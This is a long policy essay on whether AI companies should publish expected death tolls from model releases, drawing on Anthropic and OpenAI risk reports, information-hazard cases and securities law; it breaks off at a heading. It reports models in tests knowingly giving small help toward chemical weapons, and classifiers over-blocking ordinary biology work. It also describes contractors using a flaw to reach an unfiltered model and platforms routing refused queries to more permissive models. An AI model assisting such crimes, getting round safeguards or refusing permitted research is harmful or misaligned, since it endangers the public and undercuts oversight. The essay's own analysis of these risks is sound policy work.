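Anthropic had piloted the new format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report extended this to four threats. It rated the risk from sabotage by AI models, and from attackers using AI to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty.

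Anthropic had announced that these reports would "quantify risk". A rating of "very low" quantifies risk only if readers know what it means. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi doubted that any strict definition separates very low from low or medium. One reader might take "very low" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and another 1 in 100,000. For a pandemic that kills 30 million people, the first reader would expect 30,000 deaths a year on average, and the second 300.

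The report did distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk, but it described absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a good way to expose a company that relies on others to be careful. But it leaves out the danger from rivals with worse safeguards, so the public could face a high risk even if Anthropic's absolute figure is low.

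Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because being a leading developer allowed it to do useful things, such as offer nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, provide software that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, develop safety techniques that other companies could adopt, and advise policymakers. It did not estimate how many lives these benefits would save or measure them on the same scale as the risks. Anthropic said it might have to rely more on this argument if the risks rose. It also said its success might speed up rivals with weaker safeguards, a harm it could not measure.

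Anthropic was more specific about the gaps in its safeguards. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous biological answers. US government users with security clearances could use a version of the model without those classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic also admitted that it had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations after the fact, a measure it had described in 2025, because it had not found the results useful enough.

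Readers had to trust the company about other parts of the report. Anthropic blacked out a whole subsection on safeguards for public safety reasons. One entry in its list of significant safeguard changes reads only "[Redacted]", so readers cannot tell whether that change strengthened or weakened protection. METR (2026), which saw extra non-public material, thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

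In a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, published earlier that month, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent that the public benefit did not justify. Under version 3.4 of the policy, protecting a company secret is enough reason to remove text, and only an external reviewer, if there is one, has to consider whether the public's interest should have outweighed it.

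Anthropic also made an unusually plain admission in the sabotage report. In some tests where the models operated a computer, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. A company cannot count on journalists to overlook such a sentence in a long document. Axios reported the finding under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), although most of the assessment concerned what models might do without a malicious user.

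### Mythos 5 and the moved threshold

In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic judged that none of its models could do this. To meet the threshold that replaced it on 26 May, a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could complete a weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

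Two weeks later Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and limited Mythos 5 to selected users (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold. It said much the same of its models in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

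The new threshold is stricter than the old one in one respect. It covers weapons as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the old one required far greater destruction. A model that could replace the specialists needed to create another COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but might not have crossed the old one. But significant help, which Anthropic said its models might provide, is no longer enough to cross the threshold. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old one depends on whether that help extends to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

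Greenblatt wanted companies to make a clear public case whenever they weakened their policies. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic explained this revision in a single clause, saying it would "better track the threat model of concern". That explanation leaves out what a model could now do that the earlier rule would have caught.

thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to take precautions when a model seems dangerous but is technically below it. The second half of this prediction fits Mythos 5 quite well. By thezvi's account, Anthropic imposed very strict biological classifiers even though it denied that the model had crossed the threshold. If so, the public may have been about as safe as under the old wording. The cost is that outsiders can no longer use the threshold to predict what the company will do.

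The classifiers were strict enough to obstruct ordinary work in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could be used for both good and harm. The retrained classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests. The change may not have reduced safety, but if Anthropic had published a death estimate, it would have had to say whether the estimate had changed.

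### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, contains the most serious disclosure so far of a missing safeguard. From May 2025, when Anthropic began using blocking classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

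The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked checks that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have found work at one of the vendors, for instance in red-teaming, which involves deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

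To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both innocent and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

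This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming, of which staff read only 30. A malicious contractor in a red-teaming job would have had an excuse to ask dangerous questions. If five of the 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

In its February report, Anthropic listed a life sciences company, cleared government users and a few hundred others as the people who could use its models without biological filters. It had not considered the contractor platforms. Any estimate of expected deaths it published then would have relied on the same mistaken list. In August it raised its February rating for known kinds of weapons from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems remained unknown.

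Anthropic had not knowingly released a model without its safeguards, so Greenblatt's condition did not apply. But its admission shows one way to reduce the danger of publicity. The gap was closed in April and the public learned of it in August, when attackers could no longer use it. The drawback was that for four months people outside the company could not question the fix or look for other victims of the same error. A company that releases a model with a gap it cannot close soon would not have the option of waiting for a fix before disclosing it.

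The contractor platforms had a second failure. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave access to models outside their assigned work. One of them, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web reports that nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data.

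The public knows about these two incidents because Anthropic chose to describe them. It withheld another entirely, and the only public evidence of that incident's importance is a review written by a copy of Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to its internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft report's section on misalignment. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to the review, the withheld incident was among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended, and Anthropic could have published a less detailed version.

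Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not change the report. The reviewer was a Claude model and so not an independent judge of Claude models, a limitation stated in the review. Its criticisms are more credible than its praise because they went against Anthropic's interest.

The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating for misalignment. The rating was "very low" in February. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card gave it as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised it to "low" in the August report, and it repeated that rating when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

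That is a good reason to raise a rating if the rating stands for expected harm, because uncertainty gives more weight to the worst possibilities. But a one-word rating did not show readers that senior people disagreed, or by how much. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counted two increases among the four threats and said automated research had stayed at low, although the February report had rated it very low. If careful readers of a 186-page document can disagree about which ratings went up, a range of probabilities would be clearer.

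### The nearest published numbers

No AI company appears to have published an estimate of the deaths it expects from a release. The August report's discussion of new kinds of weapons probably comes closest. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic estimated the chance of each of three steps to a catastrophe: a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes.

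For a single group, multiplying these ranges gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. With ten groups, the total is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest figures thezvi reports. Anthropic expected such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If that meant 300 million deaths, the expected toll would be 1,500 to 600,000 deaths a year.

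thezvi considered even the top of this range too low. Several countries have run secret weapons programmes, pathogens have escaped from laboratories, and by thezvi's reading Anthropic itself thought the first step was probably already happening. If one group is certain to try, the upper estimates for the other two steps give 1 in 50 for that group alone. In any case, these figures describe the whole danger from such weapons. Nobody could read off from them how many deaths Anthropic's models would add.

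Anthropic stated the expected harm in dollars, though it had the figures to state it in deaths. It wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The same calculation using Greenblatt's figure of 30 million COVID-19 deaths gives 300,000 expected deaths a year. Using the lower estimate of 7 to 13 million quoted in Anthropic's February report, it gives 70,000 to 130,000.

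Anthropic may also have unpublished estimates for its own threats. In a footnote to the February report, it said it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages when deciding which threats to prioritise, and at other times reasons informally. An outside body could ask to see any such estimates without requiring new research.

OpenAI has published figures about a different danger, which are firmer in that they come from observed conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. It warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how they are measured can change the results considerably.

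Most of these people would presumably have been at risk without a chatbot. ChatGPT might prevent some deaths by directing people to help and contribute to others by responding badly. If it changed the risk of death for 1.2 million people by 1 in 10,000, it would cause or prevent 120 deaths, and OpenAI's figures cannot show which. OpenAI did report that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. In announcing this improvement, OpenAI also admitted that a product already in use had often fallen short on hard cases.

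The Risk Reports, the most detailed risk assessments that the public gets, cover catastrophic risks and leave out such deaths. Yet a company could study these deaths far more easily than deaths from a pandemic that has never happened. Anthropic deals with suicide and self-harm in separate research on safeguards.

Records of attempted misuse could also improve estimates of how many people will attempt it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. With one exception, the people involved used models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Such reports can include only the attempts a company detects, and Anthropic did not record suspicious traffic on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

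The table shows what each company disclosed about the four items that a full acknowledgement would contain. Whenever a company said that a model had reached a threshold, or might have, it also said that safeguards were in place. In only one case did a company admit that a major safeguard had been missing, and that was an accident it had already fixed.

| Case | Threshold crossed | Missing safeguard | Expected deaths | Reasons for release |
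|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule it out | None; stronger safeguards applied | None | Safeguards judged adequate |
| OpenAI's suicide-related figures, October 2025 | No catastrophic threshold involved | Weaker responses by the earlier model | None; about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of planning or intent | None tied to expected deaths |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution | None acknowledged | None | Safeguards applied |
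| Anthropic's first Risk Report, February 2026 | Denied for new kinds of weapons | Exemptions listed; contractor gap not known | None for a release; risks rated in words | General benefits of Anthropic's work |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Denied, under a threshold revised two weeks earlier | None acknowledged | None | Access restricted |
| Anthropic's second Risk Report, August 2026 | Denied for new kinds of weapons | Eleven months without biological filters for contractors | None for a release; probabilities and dollar damages for a catastrophe | General benefits of Anthropic's work |
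| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, Critical for cybersecurity | None acknowledged | None | Full cyber abilities restricted to testers |

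## Whether publicity about dangerous capabilities increases misuse

No company has announced that a model it is selling lacks a safeguard its own policy requires. Greenblatt wanted companies to announce this at release, when the objection about publicity is most serious because attackers could still exploit the gap.

Very few people have seriously tried to start an epidemic. Many who might consider it probably assume they couldn't do it, and a company's announcement could change their minds. The announcement would come from the people who tested the model, and it would name a product that anyone can open in a browser. If five groups would otherwise make a serious attempt over the next decade, one more would raise the number of attempts by 20%. The company could not take the information back, while the benefits of announcing it depend on someone else acting on the warning.

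### What each disclosure would tell an attacker

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. These include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which come from general ideas. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt a capable person to start working on it.

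An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that suits him, and if his enemies keep discussing their fear of viruses, they help him narrow that search. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, so his paper shows that the danger is possible but not that it is large.

The four things a company could disclose carry different hazards:

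| Disclosure | What an attacker could learn | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed a threshold | This model may be able to help someone like him | Idea and attention |
| A safeguard is missing | Where the company is not blocking dangerous requests | Close to a data hazard |
| The expected deaths | The company thinks an attack could succeed | Attention |
| The reasons for release | Little, unless they point to other dangerous models | Attention |

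A company that publishes only the number of deaths it expects doesn't reveal how to cause them, but it does reveal that it believes a method exists. The risk grows as the company adds detail. For critics to check the estimate, the company would have to list the threats it considered, its evidence that the model helps attackers, and the safeguards it assumed. If these details showed that nearly all the expected deaths came from one kind of attack, an attacker could also learn which kind to choose.

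A company can cause a similar problem by defending a release on the grounds that it adds little to existing risk. This implies that other models are about as useful to an attacker, and a company that argues the point carefully may name them.

Saying nothing can attract attention too. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. As an example of failed suppression, he cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. And if most AI companies published reassuring estimates, an attacker could infer the worst from silence, as the buyers in Grossman's model do, and look first at the company that had published none.

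### Al-Qaeda's memo of 1999

The best-known evidence for an attention hazard is a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

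US officials had publicly expressed concern about anthrax. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate the threat.

The journalist Alan Cullison obtained al-Qaeda's files on the subject when he bought two computers in Kabul, which the seller said had come from Atef's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that al-Zawahiri and Atef started a weapons programme in May 1999, a month after the memo, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. They had first studied Western biomedical books and publications. The technical material had therefore already been published, and al-Zawahiri said he went looking for it because of the warnings.

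Al-Zawahiri picked out the part of the American warnings about how easy the weapons were to make. An AI company that announced its model had crossed a threshold for helping amateurs would be saying something uncomfortably similar, that a weapon had become easier to make.

But the memo is one man's explanation to a colleague whose support he wanted. Al-Zawahiri was a surgeon, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had made headlines around the world, so he had other ways to learn about such weapons. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions other possible motives, including al-Qaeda's wish for a deterrent and its frustration with a stalled nuclear programme.

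The memo also came to light because al-Qaeda acted on the idea. A group that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have had no reason to write such a memo. We can conclude that public warnings may interest a serious terrorist group, but we can't tell how often they do. Al-Qaeda is not known to have carried out a biological attack, so the case is better evidence about attempts than about deaths.

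### The dispute over bird flu research

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

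The board was trying to contain a data hazard. It could do little to contain the idea, because Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September. Newspapers around the world then reported the board's request, and far more people probably heard about the experiments because of the dispute than would ever have read the papers.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Supporters of publication argued that health officials could use the findings to recognise dangerous strains in birds. Officials had also found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them.

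There is no known attack based on the papers. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because deliberate epidemics are so rare that there would probably have been none anyway. Nobody counted how many people became interested in the virus because of the argument about it.

The dispute shows the limits of redaction. A company that published only its total of expected deaths would avoid most of the data hazard, as the board hoped to do, but the total is the part most likely to make headlines.

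### What happens after software flaws become public

Attacks on computers are frequent and leave records, so researchers can measure how attackers respond when someone publishes a flaw. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, of the security company Symantec, examined data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. The Register (2012) quoted the researchers as saying that attacks on the same flaws increased "by up to five orders of magnitude" after disclosure. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) gives the range as 2 to 100,000 times.

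These numbers are weaker evidence against disclosure than they seem, partly because there were so few attacks at first. Fifteen of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure, so even a modest criminal campaign afterwards would be a huge proportional increase. Bilge and Dumitraş also had to count attacks differently, using downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. And they chose flaws that attackers were already using, whereas disclosing a flaw that nobody had exploited might have attracted no attackers at all.

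A newer study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), includes such flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, through Project Glasswing. The study compared 13 of these firms with Chinese firms, which could not use the model, and with 26 large firms elsewhere that did not yet have access. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, so attackers had many more published flaws to choose from.

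Attackers do not seem to have taken the opportunity. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Security researchers published working demonstrations of how to exploit the new flaws about as often as before, so a lack of tools does not explain why exploitation did not rise. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the targets that offer the best return.

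The study can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but exploited flaws are too rare for it to rule out a moderate change in either direction, such as a 25% increase.

The launch of Project Glasswing publicised a dangerous capability, and the Governor of the Bank of England said that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Mosk's method compares attacks on two groups of firms, so it cannot test for an attention hazard that raises attackers' interest in general. If the news had encouraged criminals to attack everyone more often, attacks on both groups would have risen and the comparison would have cancelled out the effect.

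The analogy with AI release decisions is also imperfect. A software company usually publishes a flaw together with a fix, which makes customers who install it safer. An AI company announcing a missing safeguard would probably give attackers less technical detail, but it would have no fix to offer. Mosk's result is therefore most relevant to a company that describes a gap only after closing it.

### Imitation after news coverage

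Researchers have also studied whether people copy violent acts they see in the news. The evidence is strongest for suicide. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined 14 studies of media reports about celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the following weeks. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. The team found no clear increase after general reporting on suicide.

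The difference between 13% and 30% supports Bostrom's distinction between attention and detail, because coverage had an effect overall but a larger one on the method it described. The null result for general reporting also matters, because a company's forecast of deaths involves no famous person and may resemble general reporting more than news of a celebrity's death.

Research on mass shootings is less consistent. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with firearms in the United States led to at least 0.3 more on average, and that the risk stayed higher for about 13 days. They found no such pattern for shootings that killed fewer people, which usually get less national coverage. But they inferred imitation from the way killings clustered in time and did not measure coverage. James Alan Fox and colleagues measured it in a 2021 study and found that mass shootings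 led to more news coverage, but that the coverage had little effect on later shootings, at least in the short term.

In a 2019 paper, the economist Michael Jetter estimated that one minute of al-Qaeda coverage in a 30-minute American news programme caused about one more terrorist attack in the following week. To isolate the effect of coverage, he used disasters elsewhere, which push al-Qaeda off the news. If he is right, coverage can encourage an organisation that already has weapons and wants publicity. But some of those attacks might have happened later anyway, and a group cannot develop a biological weapon in a week.

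All these studies concern people who copied someone else's act, usually with means they already had. A warning about an AI model describes an attack that nobody has carried out and that would take months of work. The percentages therefore do not apply to AI, but the findings make it hard to claim that publicity never matters.

### What AI companies have seen

AI companies could study the question directly, because they can see what people ask their models. No published data from 2025 or 2026 appear to compare the rate of attempted misuse before and after a company announced a dangerous capability.

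Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the most detailed account of biological misuse. It describes five cases in which scientists, or platforms serving them, used Anthropic's models for research that could support weapons development. Two days earlier, Google had disclosed that someone asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

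Anthropic's cases involved working scientists, several with state support, rather than amateurs inspired by a headline. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the broad subject of the disputed 2012 papers. The scientists had professional reasons for their research and would probably have pursued it whatever AI companies had announced.

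Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company presents its findings as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

The cases are better evidence about missing safeguards than about publicity. After Anthropic's filters blocked work on a grant application about the chikungunya virus, the company found that the platform behind the request automatically sent a competitor's model questions that Claude would refuse. The platform's operator regained access within days of a ban and later redirected biology questions to more permissive models. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models.

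Determined users already look for the least protected model, and a public list of missing safeguards would shorten their search. It is unclear by how much, since they can also find gaps by testing. An announcement would probably help a newcomer more than a platform operator who routinely runs such tests.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers cannot tell from this total whether publicity increases misuse, but they might be able to from the weekly figures. However, a company often announces a capability on the day it releases the model and adds new filters. More people then use the model and the company catches more misuse, so any effect of the publicity is hard to separate from these two changes.

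OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's possible cyber abilities almost four weeks before releasing the model, which allows a cleaner test. The company could check whether people tried to misuse its older models more often during those weeks, and whether attempted cyberattacks rose more than attempted ordinary fraud.

Biological misuse would be much harder to study. Suppose all 35 research efforts had been real attempts at misuse, and an announcement raised the monthly number by 25%, to about 44. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large between two months. To detect the change with any confidence, a company would need roughly six months of data from before the announcement and six from after it, and its models and filters would probably change in that time.

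### How much good scrutiny would have to do

Even if publicity leads more people to attempt attacks, disclosure may save lives by making the attempts less likely to succeed. Critics might force the company to add a safeguard, for example, or DNA suppliers might check orders more carefully.

Suppose publicity raises the number of attempts by a fraction *a*, and the resulting scrutiny cuts each attempt's chance of success by a fraction *s*. If a successful attack kills as many people as before, expected deaths change by a factor of

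(1 + *a*) × (1 − *s*)

Disclosure reduces expected deaths when this is less than 1, which means that *s* must be greater than *a*/(1 + *a*).

| Increase in attempts | Cut in success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 13% | 11.5% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

The rule applies to the whole chance of success, including the part that doesn't come from the model. In the earlier example, 200 people a year try to cause an outbreak, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 6 in 100,000. If publicity doubles the number who try, scrutiny has to bring the chance down to 3 in 100,000 to keep the expected number of outbreaks from rising. Better safeguards on the model could achieve that, because they could remove up to the full 5 in 100,000 that the model adds.

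Now suppose the chance was already 5 in 100,000 and the model raises it to 6. Perfect safeguards would remove only a sixth of the danger, so an increase in attempts of more than 20% would outweigh them. Disclosure is harder to justify on these grounds when the model adds little danger, unless scrutiny also improves defences outside the company.

The people whom publicity attracts may also differ from those who would have tried anyway. Some may only want to see whether the model will answer. If newcomers are only a fifth as likely to succeed as the others, a 25% rise in attempts from newcomers does as much harm as a 5% rise in attempts by the others, and cutting the success rate by 4.8% is enough to offset it. If publicity attracted a new group like al-Qaeda, with money and recruits, a larger cut would be needed.

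The net effect also depends on how long each change lasts. If publicity raises attempts by 25% for one month, it adds a quarter of a month's normal harm. If scrutiny then cuts the success rate by 5% for ten months, it prevents half a month's harm, so disclosure reduces harm overall even though 5% is well below the 20% in the table. The calculation is less favourable for an open-weight model, because the company cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

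Nobody has measured *a* for an announcement about AI. The closest evidence is the 13% figure for celebrity suicides, which concerns a very different act, and Mosk's finding that attacks did not double, which concerns published flaws.

Nobody has measured *s* either, but forecasts from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute give a rough idea of what safeguards could do. They imply that jailbreak protections and mandatory DNA screening would together cut the chance of a major epidemic by about 73%. If publicity raised attempts by 25%, disclosure would have to make those measures about 27 percentage points more likely to offset the increase. One company's statement seems unlikely to influence legislation that much, but it might more easily get the company to fix its own model.

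### Warning the public without helping attackers

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the danger is already public. Anthropic and OpenAI have published hundreds of pages about it, and Capital FM described Anthropic's September report as "the latest in a growing series of warnings". Bostrom would answer that repeating a public idea still makes it more prominent. That is true, but each repetition presumably adds less prominence, and by late 2026 a terrorist who followed the news would almost certainly have seen the suggestion that AI might help him.

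This reply works well for an announcement that a model has crossed a threshold, and fairly well for a published total of expected deaths. It does not work for the disclosure of a missing safeguard, since perhaps no one outside the company knew it was missing.

Another reply is that defenders need the warnings too. The American government began building a national stockpile of medicines in the same years that its officials' public warnings about anthrax apparently caught al-Zawahiri's interest. After someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the government sent antibiotics from the stockpile to people who might have been exposed. An assessment of the warnings that includes the memo as a harm should also include the stockpile as a benefit.

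Defenders need more than a total number of expected deaths to know what to prepare for. A hospital would want to know whether to expect a chemical attack or a virus, and a DNA supplier would want to know what to look for. The company could tell them privately, or let an independent body decide who needs to know. Private warnings would put less pressure on the company, since customers and legislators cannot object to a release they know nothing about. The public may need to know only the total and that a safeguard is missing.

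Companies can also choose how vividly they describe the deaths they expect. Bostrom used the term "evocation hazard" for the danger that a vivid presentation triggers harmful thoughts that dry prose would not. In 1987, Vienna newspapers adopted guidelines for less sensational reporting of subway suicides, and suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% from the first half of that year to the second. This evidence is limited because it comes from one city and a small number of cases, but the decline lasted.

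Anthropic took similar care in its September report, which left out the names of the institutions and countries, the specific agents involved and the research techniques. The report disclosed more about cyberattacks, including snippets of malicious code and of the prompts that attackers used (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

The company could not control the headlines, though. Anthropic wrote that it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, but Capital FM's headline still described a possible attempt to make biological weapons. Headlines about an estimate of 1,000 expected deaths would probably be more misleading, even if the company carefully explained that the most likely number was zero.

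The company has more control over timing. If it intends to acknowledge expected deaths, it would do better to speak several weeks before the release than on launch day, because attackers cannot yet use the model and critics can still demand the missing safeguard. Some of the interest the announcement attracts may last until the model is available. If the objections persuade the company to finish the safeguard first, people who are still interested will find a better protected model.

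## Laws that require, restrict or penalise such statements

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in October 2026, with two outside law firms named on the cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commenter who raised the legal objection could not imagine a company's lawyers approving an acknowledgement that a release would cause deaths, but lawyers helped Anthropic publish this warning, which is almost as alarming.

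Lawyers will approve some frightening statements, including this one, because securities law punishes companies for failing to disclose risks. Tort law gives them a reason to withhold approval, since anything a company admits about a danger may help the people it harms to sue.

### What a prospectus has to cover

A company selling shares to the American public must describe the main risks of investing in it. Lawyers usually want a long list, because investors who were warned find it harder to claim that the company deceived them. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) says companies often use these sections to prevent shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's risk section took up 93 of its filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from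 runaway AI*. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that few public companies, if any, had ever warned that their technology might cause human extinction.

The prospectus still falls well short of what Greenblatt wanted. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. This warning covers what might go wrong with any model, and a company can give it without expecting any deaths. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

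The filing also measures harm by shareholders' losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, and proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone endangered by a release cannot use that duty to demand an estimate of the harm.

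Securities law has a test that resembles a calculation of expected deaths. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on its probability and magnitude. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 0.1% chance that its model will cause a pandemic that kills a million people and bankrupts the company. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, but the expected loss to shareholders is $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. A lawyer could argue that investors would not care about so small a loss. No court appears to have decided whether the deaths would make the risk important enough to disclose.

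A company can mislead investors by describing a harm as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company over filings that warned of privacy problems in general but omitted a flaw the company had already found. A court would have to go further to hold that "our models could cause harm" is misleading if the company privately forecasts 1,000 deaths, because those deaths have not happened and probably never will.

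OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In December it was still preparing for a possible listing in 2027. Anthropic's warnings did not deter investors. The company raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

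### California and New York

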